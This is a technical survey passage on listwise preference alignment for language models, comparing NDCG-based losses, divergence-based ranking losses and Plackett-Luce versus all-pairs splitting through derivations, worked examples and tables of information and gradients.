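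$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{2^{\psi_i}-1}{\log_2(1+p_i)}, \qquad \mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\max \mathrm{DCG}}$$

With labels of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the order A, B, C has an NDCG of 1. Swapping the bottom two lowers it to 0.968, and swapping the top two lowers it to 0.888, whereas Kendall's tau is 0.33 in both cases. The scale is compressed, since even the reversed order scores 0.725. With the nearly tied labels, the reversed order scores 0.978, so NDCG barely penalizes misordering responses whose labels are almost equal.

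Gradient descent cannot optimize NDCG directly. The metric depends on the scores only through the positions they give the responses, so small changes in the scores usually leave it unchanged, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### Permutative Preference Alignment

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, replace exact sorting with a smooth version called NeuralSort. Exact sorting amounts to multiplying the list by a matrix of zeros and ones, in which each row picks out the response for one place. NeuralSort fills row i with fractions:

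$$\hat P_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left( \frac{(K+1-2i)\,s_j - \sum_m |s_j - s_m|}{T} \right)$$

The temperature T controls the blur. For the implicit rewards 0.5, 0.8 and −0.5 and T = 1, the matrix is:

| Place | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Third | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.66 |

B has the largest share of first place, but A has almost as much. At T = 0.1, B's share rises to 0.95. Each row sums to one, apart from rounding, but the columns do not: A's shares add up to 1.13 and C's to 0.85, which would count A's gain too heavily. Zhao and colleagues therefore apply Sinkhorn scaling, which rescales rows and columns in turn until both sum to one. The loss is then minus the smoothed NDCG:

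$$\ell_{\mathrm{PPA}} = -\frac{1}{\max \mathrm{DCG}} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\big(\mathrm{scale}(\hat P)\, G\big)_i}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

where G is the vector of gains. They also tried ApproxNDCG, which keeps the gains exact and smooths the positions. It estimates a response's position as one plus a sum of logistic functions, each of which is close to 1 if another response scores well above it and close to 0 if that response scores well below.

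In tests on Qwen2-0.5B, losses that approximated true NDCG more closely tended to produce worse language models. Zhao and colleagues point to the flat regions and gradient spikes that appear as the approximation gets closer. They also suggest that strict step functions force good responses apart even when their labels are nearly equal. These results weaken the argument for optimising the metric itself, since the best-performing loss was a smoothed variant of it.

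Their theoretical case against DPO is also weaker than it looks. For a single pair, a DPO loss below log 2 (0.693) guarantees the right order. Zhao and colleagues show that this threshold fails for lists. If three responses, from best to worst, have scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, the average loss over the pairs is 0.662, but the last two are in the wrong order. A lower threshold does work. Each wrongly ordered pair adds at least 0.693 to the total loss, so an average below 0.231 over the three pairs guarantees the right order. A high NDCG doesn't guarantee the right order either, since only a value of exactly 1 rules out errors.

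Zhao and colleagues also argue that NDCG training corrects more of the pairs that the reference policy ordered wrongly. They observed this in their experiments, but in their proof they assume most of the conclusion by starting from the premise that NDCG training is more likely than DPO to score the better response above the worse one.

### Sorting networks and adaptive margins

Zhou and colleagues optimise the same metric with different scores and a different sorting method. They call the result Direct Ranking Preference Optimization, or DRPO. Its score drops the reference policy:

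$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + m\,k(y) - \gamma\, V_{k(y)}$$

Here k(y) is the response's place in the correct ranking, counted from zero, and m and γ are constants. The term m k(y) adds more to the scores of lower-ranked responses. With m = 0.1, the third-ranked response gets an extra 0.2, which the best response must make up to be sorted first. V is a moving average of the log-probability per token of past responses in the same place. Because V is negative, subtracting it raises a response's score, and this increase grows for worse responses as the model learns to make them less likely.

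A sorting network then compares neighbours in alternating layers, first positions 1–2, 3–4 and so on, then 2–3, 4–5 and so on. It blends each pair of responses by an amount that depends on the difference between their scores, rather than swapping them outright. If A scores 0.5 and stands above B, which scores 0.8, a blending function with a steepness of 1 performs 79% of a swap. With labels of 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, the upper position gets a blended label of 0.21 × 0.8 + 0.79 × 0.5, or 0.56. Each step keeps every row and column of the matrix summing to one, so the method needs no Sinkhorn scaling. The blended labels go into the NDCG formula, and training maximises the result.

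To justify the metric, Zhou and colleagues showed that NDCG and win rate rose together during DRPO training on models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters. This evidence is weak, because almost anything that improves during a successful run will correlate with win rate. NDCG is also mismatched with win rate, because it measures how the model ranks existing responses rather than the quality of the responses it writes.

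Part of DRPO's advantage comes from the new score. On Qwen1.5-0.5B, with GPT-4 as the judge, the complete method won 42.8% of comparisons against the dataset's preferred responses. Replacing the new score with the implicit reward reduced this to 38.3%. Keeping the new score but replacing NDCG with a cross-entropy between the predicted and correct sorting matrices reduced it to 33.1%. When Zhou and colleagues gave the new score to PiRank, an earlier differentiable ranking loss, its win rate rose from 26.1% to 42.4%, within the margin of error of DRPO's result.

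### A divergence between higher and lower ranks

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* drops the metric as well as the likelihood. Its method, f-RPO, splits ranked responses into two overlapping distributions and trains the model to tell them apart. To build them, one draws a rank i from 1 to K − 1 with probability proportional to K − i. The higher-ranked distribution takes the response at rank i. The lower-ranked distribution takes a response from some rank j below it, with probability proportional to j − i, so that distant ranks count more. For a list of three, this gives the following weights:

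| Rank | Weight in the higher distribution, Hᵢ | Weight in the lower distribution, Lᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 3 | 0 | 7/9 |

Let R(y) be the ratio of the two distributions' densities at response y. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of this ratio over the lower distribution. A standard inequality turns it into something a network can optimise. For any function T of the response,

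$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{higher}}[T] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{lower}}[f^*(T)] \;\le\; D_f(\mathrm{higher} \,\|\, \mathrm{lower})$$

where f* is the convex conjugate of f, and the two sides are equal when T = f′(R). f-RPO sets T to an increasing function of the implicit reward and trains the language model to raise the left-hand side. The two versions that worked best use total variation, with T = σ(s)/2, and reverse KL divergence, with T = −e^{−s}. Apart from constants, their losses for one list are

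$$\ell_{\mathrm{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (L_i - H_i)\,\sigma(s_i), \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{RKL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big(H_i\, e^{-s_i} + L_i\, s_i\big)$$

where sᵢ is the implicit reward of the response at rank i. For three responses, the total-variation loss pushes the best one up with a weight of 0.67 and the middle one up with 0.11, and pushes the worst one down with 0.78, each before the factor of one half. It never subtracts one response's score from another's. The reverse-KL loss has no lower limit on a single list, because it keeps falling as the last response's reward falls.

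The paper proves that the optimal implicit reward preserves the true order, provided that

$$H_i L_j \ge H_j L_i \quad \text{for all } i < j$$

In words, the ratio of H to L at each rank must be at least as large as at any rank below it. The weights above satisfy this condition. The theorem also assumes that a hidden utility ranks the responses without noise.

For reverse KL, the optimal reward is log R(y). With lists of three independent samples, a response better than 90% of the alternatives has a reward of 2.53, a median response has 0.09, and one better than only 10% has −2.31. These rewards depend only on a response's percentile, so f-RPO, like Plackett-Luce, ignores how much better one response is than another. The experiments used the size of reward differences only to select the data, leaving out any prompt on which two neighbouring responses had reward scores less than 0.5 apart.

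Preserving the order of the rewards does not yet put the trained model's probabilities in the right order, because the reference policy may strongly favour a worse response. For every neighbouring pair that the reference policy has the wrong way round, the theorem requires

$$\beta \;\le\; \frac{s^*(y_i) - s^*(y_{i+1})}{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

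where s* is the optimal implicit reward and yᵢ the response at rank i. If the optimal rewards differ by 1 and the log-probabilities by 50, which is easily possible when one response is longer, β must be 0.02 or less. The experiments used 0.1. The condition must hold for the worst pair across all prompts, so it explains the role of β better than it helps a developer choose a value.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on the divergence. For total variation, f′ takes just two values, so the optimal rewards only separate responses into an upper and a lower group. Responses in the same group have equal rewards, so no β can correct the reference policy's order between them. In practice, training stops long before this optimum, and total variation still gave the best win rates on three of the four models tested.

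The proof also assumes that the implicit reward can exactly equal its target, log R. This may not be possible because a policy's probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the overall level of the implicit rewards for each prompt, and log R may have a different level. DPO and PL-DPO avoid this problem by comparing responses, but f-RPO and LiPO's pointwise losses both have it.

### Values or order

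Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give the strongest theoretical support for values in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They prove that no algorithm given only ordinal comparisons can systematically find the model people would most prefer. A model with limited capacity might have to choose between correcting a factual error on one prompt and improving the style on another, and the order of responses within each prompt doesn't show which matters more. They collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for better responses, and found that adding this information improved results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard.

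The gaps between Plackett-Luce scores vary in size, and we estimate them from how often judges disagree. But most prompts have only one ranking, which can't show how often judges disagree on that prompt. Agreement also doesn't measure how important a difference is, since judges may all prefer one response only because the other has a typo.

The metric-based methods only partly meet Whitfill and Slocum's demand. LiPO's labels have the same average for every prompt, and NDCG divides each list's score by the highest score that list could reach. Swapping the top two responses lowers NDCG by 0.11 when the labels are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and still lowers it by 0.09 when all three labels are a tenth as large. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), which trains image generators, turns the reward values in each list into weights that sum to zero. This keeps the relative sizes within a list but removes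 any offset between prompts.

Defenders of likelihoods can reply that a reward model may rank responses correctly even when its scores are wrong. Squaring the labels 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 for responses A, B and C keeps their order but raises the gain gap between A and B from 1.2 to 2.3 times the gap between B and C. LiPO-λ would then weight the pairs differently, while a Plackett-Luce fit would not change because it uses only the order. This is a practical concern because Thies and colleagues found mixed calibration among reward models.

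Zhao and colleagues report that using the labels directly as gains, instead of 2^ψ − 1, made little difference, and conclude that getting the order right is what matters. However, the two gain formulas are almost proportional for labels between 0 and 1, so the test barely changed the gains. In search, where grades can run up to 4, 2^ψ − 1 gives a grade of 4 a gain 15 times that of a grade of 1.

Human rankings usually don't include numerical scores. Tang and Feng note that annotators may provide partial rankings, top-k selections or a single best response. Liu and colleagues handled human rankings by setting each win probability to 1 or 0, which gives three ranked responses the labels 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17 whatever their quality. LiPO-λ still slightly outperformed DPO on such data, but any advantage there must come from the position weights, since the labels encode only the order.

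The discount also needs a justification. It came from search, where users read a results page from the top. *RLPO* (2026) uses NDCG weights to rank product reviews, where the discount also reflects what readers see. A chatbot user usually sees one response, so it is unclear why third place should be worth half as much as first. Zhou and colleagues argue that people care most about the responses they like best, but this supports any discount that gives lower places less weight, not NDCG's in particular.

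Their tests of four discounts gave win rates between 40.4% and 43.4%, with margins of error above four points, so the results do not show that the logarithmic discount is better. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Qwen2-0.5B, the logarithmic discount had a win rate of 64.3% against the starting model, and three alternatives had between 62.5% and 63.2%. DPO on all pairs reached 63.8%, so the metric beat it only with the logarithmic discount, by 0.5 points.

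## How much information a ranking carries, and how much splitting loses

Splitting a ranking into all its pairs loses no data, because the pairs determine the order. Any loss of precision comes from treating the pairs as independent.

### Error bounds for a linear reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the two fits in a setting simple enough for proofs. They assumed a linear reward,

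$$r(x,y) = \theta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$$

where φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d numbers that describe the prompt and response, and θ holds the weights to be learned. In a language model, φ would be the output of every layer but the last, so the setting corresponds to training only the last layer of a reward model. Judges rank K responses to each of n prompts according to Plackett-Luce.

To measure the error, one takes every pair of responses in the data, subtracts the true gap between their scores from the estimated gap, and calculates the root mean square of the results. Zhu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this error stays below the following limits (leaving out a regularization term):

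$$\text{full ranking: } C\sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\gamma_1^2\, n}} \qquad\qquad \text{all pairs: } C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma_2^2\, n}}$$

C is a constant, and γ₁ and γ₂ shrink as the range of possible rewards widens. Both limits halve when the number of rankings quadruples. But the K⁴ makes the limit for the full likelihood grow with the square of the list length, by a factor of 16 for lists of four and 81 for lists of nine. Zhu and colleagues think this factor probably comes from a loose proof. The limits only cap the error, so comparing them doesn't show which estimator is better. Neither limit shrinks as K grows, so neither reflects the extra information in a longer list.

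Their result for large n does separate the two. As the number of rankings grows, both estimates settle around the true weights with a normal distribution:

$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta_{\text{full}}-\theta) \to \mathcal N(0,\; I^{-1}), \qquad \sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta_{\text{pairs}}-\theta) \to \mathcal N(0,\; \Sigma^{-1} J\, \Sigma^{-1})$$

I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a given kind of data can determine the scores or, here, the weights behind them. Σ is the average curvature of the pairwise loss, and J is the variance of its gradient from one ranking to the next. If the pairs were independent, J would equal Σ and the second variance would reduce to Σ⁻¹. By standard theory, the first variance is never larger than the second, so the full likelihood is asymptotically more efficient, but the theory doesn't give the size of the difference.

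Zhu and colleagues checked the prediction in a simulation. They drew the features and the true weights from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, then fitted both estimators to between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses. Both errors shrank with more rankings. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and the gap was larger for lists of nine. They plotted the errors but gave no figures for the gap, and the simulation involved no language model.

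However, more precise scores do not guarantee a better policy. In another example from the same paper, with four possible responses, a policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how much data it has. Some responses appear too rarely in the data, so one of them can get a high estimate by luck. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty before choosing fixes the problem. Because the example applies to rankings as well as pairs, a developer may gain more from better coverage of the possible responses than from a more efficient likelihood.

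### The value of a ranking in comparisons

The difference is easy to calculate if all K responses are equally good and judges follow Plackett-Luce exactly. The Fisher information is the variance of the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the scores. Since the responses are interchangeable, we can sum it over the list and work with one number.

Suppose a judge picks the best of m equal responses. The derivative is 1 − 1/m for the chosen response and −1/m for each of the others, so the squares add up to

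$$\left(1-\frac1m\right)^2 + \frac{m-1}{m^2} = 1-\frac1m$$

For a single comparison, m is 2 and the total is one half. A full ranking consists of choices among K responses, then K − 1, and so on down to two. The derivatives at different stages are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

$$\sum_{m=2}^{K}\left(1-\frac1m\right) = K - H_K, \qquad H_K = 1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K$$

Dividing by one half shows that a full ranking is worth 2(K − H_K) independent comparisons, spread evenly over the pairs in the list. This is 2.33 comparisons for three responses, 3.83 for four and 12.3 for nine. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) derives a limit on estimation error for Plackett-Luce data that contains the factor 1 − H_K/K, which is K − H_K divided by the length of the list.

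Adding a response to a list raises the total by 2(1 − 1/K) comparisons, where K is the new length. The ninth response, for example, adds 1.78. The total therefore grows almost in proportion to the length of the list, while the number of pairs grows with the square of the length.

A judge who names the best response makes only the first of these choices, which carries as much information as 2(K − 1)/K comparisons. That number is 1.5 for four responses and 1.78 for nine, and it stays below 2 however long the list is. Naming the best of a hundred responses reveals almost nothing about how the other 99 compare with each other.

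An early experiment agrees with this calculation. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) tested an algorithm on simulated driving and landing tasks and reported that it learned as well from rankings of three options as from preferred choices among five. By the formulas above, each ranking is worth 2.33 comparisons and each choice 1.6.

A top-k ranking carries more information than the winner alone and less than a full ranking. Ordering the best three of nine responses gives as much information as 5.2 comparisons, or 42% of what the full ranking gives. Both figures depend on the Gumbel noise of Plackett-Luce. For a broader family of noise distributions, *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) compares full rankings with winner-only feedback and leaves the cases between them as an open problem.

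There is also a limit to how much information any judgement of the list can provide. Hajek and colleagues considered an oracle that reveals the judge's noisy impression of each response as a number. Under Plackett-Luce, those numbers would carry as much information as 2(K − 1) comparisons, which is 16 for nine responses. The order alone provides 77% of that information for nine responses, but only half for two, because knowing that A beat B doesn't tell us by how much.

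### What the all-pairs fit keeps

In the all-pairs fit, as shown earlier, the derivative for each response is its expected rank minus its actual rank. If all responses are equally good, each is equally likely to get any rank from 1 to K, and the squared derivatives add up to K(K² − 1)/12. The scores can vary in K − 1 independent directions, since adding a constant to all of them changes nothing, so the variance of the derivative in each direction is K(K + 1)/12.

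The precision of the fit also depends on how quickly the derivative responds to a change in the scores. Each pair of equal responses contributes a curvature of 1/4, which gives a slope of K/4 in every direction. The information in each direction is the square of the slope divided by the variance, so the total is

$$(K-1)\,\frac{(K/4)^2}{K(K+1)/12} = \frac{3K(K-1)}{4(K+1)}$$

Dividing by K − H_K gives the fraction of the ranking's information that splitting keeps:

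$$\frac{3K(K-1)}{4(K+1)(K-H_K)}$$

The table gives the value of one ranking in independent comparisons, assuming equally good responses and a true Plackett-Luce model.

| Responses | Pairs | Full likelihood | All-pairs fit | Best response only | Kept by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 1.33 | 96% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 1.50 | 94% |
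| 7 | 21 | 8.81 | 7.88 | 1.71 | 89% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.34 | 10.80 | 1.78 | 88% |

The fraction falls slowly towards 75% as lists grow, and is still 78% at 100 responses. A developer who splits rankings of four would need about 6% more of them to match the full likelihood, or 14% more for rankings of nine. With the same data, the typical error would be 3% larger for rankings of four and 7% larger for rankings of nine.

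Splitting loses far more information if the developer keeps only pairs that do not overlap. Four responses yield two such pairs, which retain 52% of the full ranking's information. Nine responses yield four pairs, with one response left over, and retain 32%. Hajek and colleagues proved that this method, like all-pairs splitting, needs at most a logarithmic factor more data than the best possible method. Their bound leaves out constant factors, such as the roughly threefold loss of information with nine responses.

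The same calculation suggests how to combine rankings with single comparisons, which the Bradley-Terry model does not specify. If a single comparison has a weight of 1, the best weight for each pair from a list of K responses is the slope divided by the variance, or 3/(K + 1). Each of the 36 pairs from a list of nine should then count as 0.3 of a comparison, for a total of 10.8, and each of the 6 pairs from a list of four as 0.6, for a total of 3.6. The longer list should therefore count three times as much as the shorter one. This ratio is between InstructGPT's equal weighting and the six-to-one ratio of unweighted pairs.

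Responses in real candidate lists differ in quality. For the running example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the same formulas for the two variances show that splitting keeps 99% of the information about the gap between A and B, 95% for A and C, and 91% for B and C. These figures are close to the 96% for three equal responses, though other scores or longer lists could give larger losses. Unequal quality also reduces the absolute amount of information. A comparison between responses two points apart gives only 42% as much information about their gap as a comparison between equal responses, because the outcome is easier to predict.

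Losses this small are hard to detect in a training experiment. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) trained reward models for simulated robots on rankings of three, four or five camera images, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. They fitted the same kind of rankings with Plackett-Luce and with all pairs, and found no significant difference in the robots' success rates after correcting for multiple tests. Splitting lists of these lengths loses 4% to 8% of the information, according to the equal-quality formula. The experiment could not have detected such a loss, because with five runs per setting the average success rates had standard errors of up to 22 percentage points.

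### When the algorithm chooses the list

The number of comparisons grows with the list length K, but the error bounds in Zhu and colleagues do not improve. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) list two other analyses whose bounds also get worse as lists grow. Their own bound, for an algorithm that chooses which responses the judge will rank, improves with longer lists.

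In each round, their algorithm receives a prompt and picks up to K responses from a larger pool. It starts with the most informative pair, then adds responses one by one as long as the average uncertainty about the list does not fall. A judge ranks the list according to Plackett-Luce, and the algorithm updates a linear reward. After T rounds, it outputs a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. If every list has K responses, the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most the following amounts, apart from constants and logarithmic factors:

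$$\text{full ranking: } \frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}} + \frac{d^2K^4e^{6B}}{T} \qquad\qquad \text{all pairs: } \frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}} + \frac{d^2e^{6B}}{T}$$

B is an upper limit on the length of the weight vector θ. The first term is the same for both and halves when the list length quadruples. This fits the count of comparisons, since four times the information should halve the error. Lee and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall smaller than the order of d/(K√T), which leaves open whether longer lists could help even more.

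The second term shrinks faster as T grows, so it eventually becomes negligible. Only the full likelihood has a factor of K⁴ in this term, which Lee and colleagues offer as a theoretical explanation for the success of splitting in InstructGPT. With five features, lists of five and B = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term drops below the first only after about 20 million rankings for the pairwise version and about 8 trillion for the full likelihood. The bounds therefore explain how the error scales in the long run better than they explain results on a dataset of ordinary size.

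Lee and colleagues tested both versions in a simulation with five features, 100 prompts and 100 possible responses to each. After 200 rounds with lists of five, the average shortfall was 0.04 for the full likelihood and 0.02 for the pairwise version. With lists of ten, the pairwise version ran 200 rounds in 1.31 seconds, compared with 6.89 seconds for the full likelihood.

Both advantages come largely from the choice of lists. To measure a list's uncertainty under the full likelihood, the algorithm must average over the rankings a judge might give, and Lee and colleagues approximated this average with five random rankings. The pairwise version doesn't need this average, so its choices are exact, and Lee and colleagues attribute its better results to this difference. When the lists were chosen at random, the shortfalls were nearly equal, at 0.08 for the full likelihood and 0.07 for pairs.

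The two versions also update the reward differently. The full-likelihood version takes one step for each stage of a ranking, while the pairwise version takes one for each pair, so a list of five requires ten pairwise steps. Neither version fits all the data by maximum likelihood. The pairwise updates take more time in total, and the pairwise version runs faster overall only because choosing the list takes less time. A developer who already has a fixed set of ranked responses has no lists to choose, so these results give little reason to expect splitting to produce a faster or better fit.

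Longer lists also helped when the features came from a language model. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, to turn prompts and responses into 2,048 features each, and a seven-billion-parameter reward model based on Mistral to simulate the judge. They tested only the pairwise version, on 5,000 prompts from Nectar and 5,000 from a search dataset with 100 candidate answers per question. Over 20,000 rounds, the shortfall decreased as the maximum list length rose from two to seven. On Nectar, the algorithm chose an average of 4.76 responses when allowed up to seven, because adding the rest would have lowered the list's average uncertainty.

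### Independent verdicts from one judge

All these gains assume that a judge forms an independent impression of every response. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) used this assumption in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* to reduce the number of judge queries a reinforcement-learning algorithm needs, then questioned whether it holds.

Their algorithm estimates the reward of a new attempt at a task by comparing it many times with a fixed reference attempt. Under Plackett-Luce, the outcomes of pairs that share no response are independent, even if they come from the same ranking. The algorithm can therefore put several copies of both attempts into one list of K responses and get K/2 independent comparisons from a single ranking. For short lists, this reduces the number of queries by a factor proportional to K.

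Wang and colleagues warn that the saving "might be an artifact of the PL model", because a person is unlikely to judge each copy independently. Suppose a list contains five copies of A and five of B, and the two are equally good. Under Plackett-Luce, the full ranking carries as much information as 7.9 comparisons of A with B. A real judge who prefers A would place every copy of A above every copy of B, and that ranking carries as much information as one comparison.

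Candidate lists rarely contain exact copies, but one opinion can still affect many pairs. An annotator who dislikes bullet points may rank four bulleted responses below five plain ones. That ranking produces 20 pairs in favour of plain text, all from one person's taste. Twenty comparisons, each by a different annotator, would be much better evidence of how people in general feel about bullet points.

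Shared opinions can also reverse the order of the two estimators, making the all-pairs fit more precise than the full likelihood. In the earlier example of near-copies, half the judges rank A and A′ above B, and the other half rank B first. Under Plackett-Luce with equal scores, each ranking would be worth 1.56 comparisons of B with the other two. But with n such rankings, the all-pairs fit estimates the gap between B and A with a variance of 4/n, the same as from n separate comparisons of A and B. The full likelihood has a variance of 4.9/n, as well as the bias against B described earlier. Adding more copies of A would not reduce the variance of the all-pairs fit.

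## How the gradients of pairwise and full-ranking losses differ

The loss determines how strongly each training step pushes each response's score up or down. Gradient descent moves a score in the direction opposite to the derivative of the loss, so a negative derivative raises the score. All-pairs splitting and Plackett-Luce usually push a given response's score in the same direction, but they differ in how strongly they push each score in the list.

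### The push at each rank

The Plackett-Luce loss is a sum over stages. At stage k it is

$$\ell_k = -s_{\tau(k)} + \log \sum_{j \ge k} e^{s_{\tau(j)}}$$

The derivative of the log term with respect to a remaining response's score is that response's choice probability at the stage. The first term subtracts 1 for the response that won. A response at rank i is available from stage 1 to stage i and wins the last of these, so

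$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\mathrm{PL}}}{\partial s_{\tau(i)}} = \sum_{k=1}^{i} p_k(\tau(i)) - 1, \qquad p_k(\tau(i)) = \frac{e^{s_{\tau(i)}}}{\sum_{j \ge k} e^{s_{\tau(j)}}}$$

The bottom response is the only option at the last stage, so its probability there is 1. This cancels the −1 and leaves the sum of its probabilities over the K − 1 stages it lost.

The derivative of the all-pairs loss with respect to a response's score is the response's actual rank minus its expected rank, as shown earlier. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down by the same amount, which is the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome.

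For responses A, B and C with scores 2, 1 and 0, and the observed ranking A, B, C, the derivatives are:

| Response | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Plackett-Luce total | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 − 1 | – | −0.335 | −0.388 |
| B | 0.245 | 0.731 − 1 | −0.024 | 0 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.269 | +0.359 | +0.388 |

Under all-pairs splitting, losing to A pushes B down by 0.269 and beating C pushes it up by 0.269. These cancel because B is equally far from A and C. Plackett-Luce gives B the same upward push for beating C, but a downward push of only 0.245 for losing to A. This push is smaller because B and C compete for the same first choice and share a total downward push of 0.335. Separate comparisons with A would push them down by 0.269 and 0.119, or 0.388 in total.

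The difference is larger in longer lists. At the start of PL-DPO training all implicit rewards are zero, so with nine responses the choice probabilities are 1/9, 1/8, 1/7 and so on. Plackett-Luce then raises the top six responses (the sixth by only 0.004) and lowers the last three. All-pairs splitting raises the top four, leaves the fifth unchanged and lowers the last four.

### Limits on the push

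Both losses can push a response at rank i down by at most i − 1, one unit for each response that the judge ranked above it. All-pairs splitting can push it up by as much as K − i, one unit for each response below it, but Plackett-Luce can push it up by at most 1. Under Plackett-Luce, the top response takes part in only one choice, and being chosen there pushes it up by at most 1. The bottom response takes part in K − 1 choices and is passed over in all of them, so its downward push can reach K − 1.

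Suppose a model scores the judge's favourite of nine responses at −5 and the other eight at 0. The gradient raising the favourite's score has size 1.00 under Plackett-Luce and 7.95 when the ranking is split into all pairs. If the model instead scores the judge's last choice at 5 and the others at 0, the gradient lowering that score is 7.77 under Plackett-Luce and 7.95 with all pairs. Plackett-Luce therefore corrects an overrated bad response much more strongly than an underrated good one. A version that builds rankings from the worst response up would have the opposite bias.

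### Sums, averages and the learning rate

Some implementations sum the terms of a list's loss and others average them. The table gives the total upward push on a list at the start of training, which equals the total downward push.

| Loss | 2 responses | 4 responses | 9 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, summed over stages | 0.50 | 1.17 | 2.99 |
| Plackett-Luce, averaged over stages | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
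| All pairs, summed | 0.50 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| All pairs, averaged | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

InstructGPT's loss averages over pairs, while the usual PL-DPO formula sums over stages. With nine responses and the same learning rate, PL-DPO's initial push would be almost 11 times as large, so an experiment comparing the two this way would partly be comparing step sizes. Wu and colleagues prove that, for scores linear in the model's parameters, the summed PL-DPO gradient has length at most 2βKM, where M is the maximum length of a response's feature vector. The step size in their convergence guarantee therefore shrinks as lists grow.

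Adam and its variants, the standard optimisers for language models, reduce this problem. They divide each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant changes little. However, they do not correct the balance within a loss. If a batch mixes lists of four and nine responses, summing gives the longer lists more influence. If the loss has a second term, such as PRO's supervised term, switching from a sum to an average changes the balance between the two terms.

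The two losses still differ after averaging. The top response gets the same initial push, 1/K, under both, but with nine responses, the initial push on the bottom one is 0.229 under Plackett-Luce and 0.111 under all-pairs splitting. A fair comparison therefore needs a separate learning-rate search for each loss.

### From scores to tokens

When the score is the implicit reward, the gradient continues into the language model's own probabilities. If gᵢ is the derivative for response yᵢ, then

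$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{K} g_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{K} g_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where y_{i,t} is the response's t-th token and y_{i,<t} the tokens before it. The reference policy affects gᵢ but has no gradient of its own. Every token in a response gets the same weight, βgᵢ. With β = 0.1, each token of A in the example has a weight of −0.0335, whether it belongs to the sentence that won the comparison or to a polite greeting.

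Responses that open with the same words share the gradient for those words, so their weights add. The derivatives sum to zero over the list, so an opening common to all K responses has zero net gradient. If only A and C share an opening, its weight before multiplying by β is −0.335 + 0.359 = 0.024, so Plackett-Luce makes the opening slightly less likely even though the best response begins with it. Under all-pairs splitting, the two weights cancel in this example.

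The effect on a token also depends on its current probability. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores to probabilities with a softmax. If we treat the logits as independently adjustable, a gradient step that makes a token with probability p less likely lowers its logit in proportion to 1 − p and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's probability. An unlikely token in a rejected response therefore still has its logit lowered by almost the full amount. The most likely other token at that position gets the largest increase, and it may not occur in any of the ranked responses.

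### Extra weight on the strongest rejected responses

Softmax-DPO, the loss for data in which the judge names only the best response, consists of the first Plackett-Luce stage. Its gradient pushes each rejected response down by that response's choice probability. Chen and colleagues separate this into the total push, which equals the push on the winner, and each rejected response's share of it:

$$\frac{e^{s_l}}{\sum_{l' \ne w} e^{s_{l'}}}$$

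where w is the winner and l a rejected response. Rejected responses with high implicit rewards, usually called hard negatives, get most of the push. Chen and colleagues credit this weighting with making training more effective and stable than with DPO.

Separate DPO comparisons also favour hard negatives, but only up to a point. Once a rejected response scores well above the winner, its push is already close to 1 and can hardly grow. A third option, direct multi-preference optimization (DMPO), compares the winner with the average reward of the rejected responses, which gives them all the same weight. For a winner with an implicit reward of 0, the downward pushes are:

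| Reward of the rejected response | Softmax-DPO | Separate DPO pairs, summed | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.862 | 0.993 | 0.318 |
| 3 | 0.117 | 0.953 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.731 | 0.318 |

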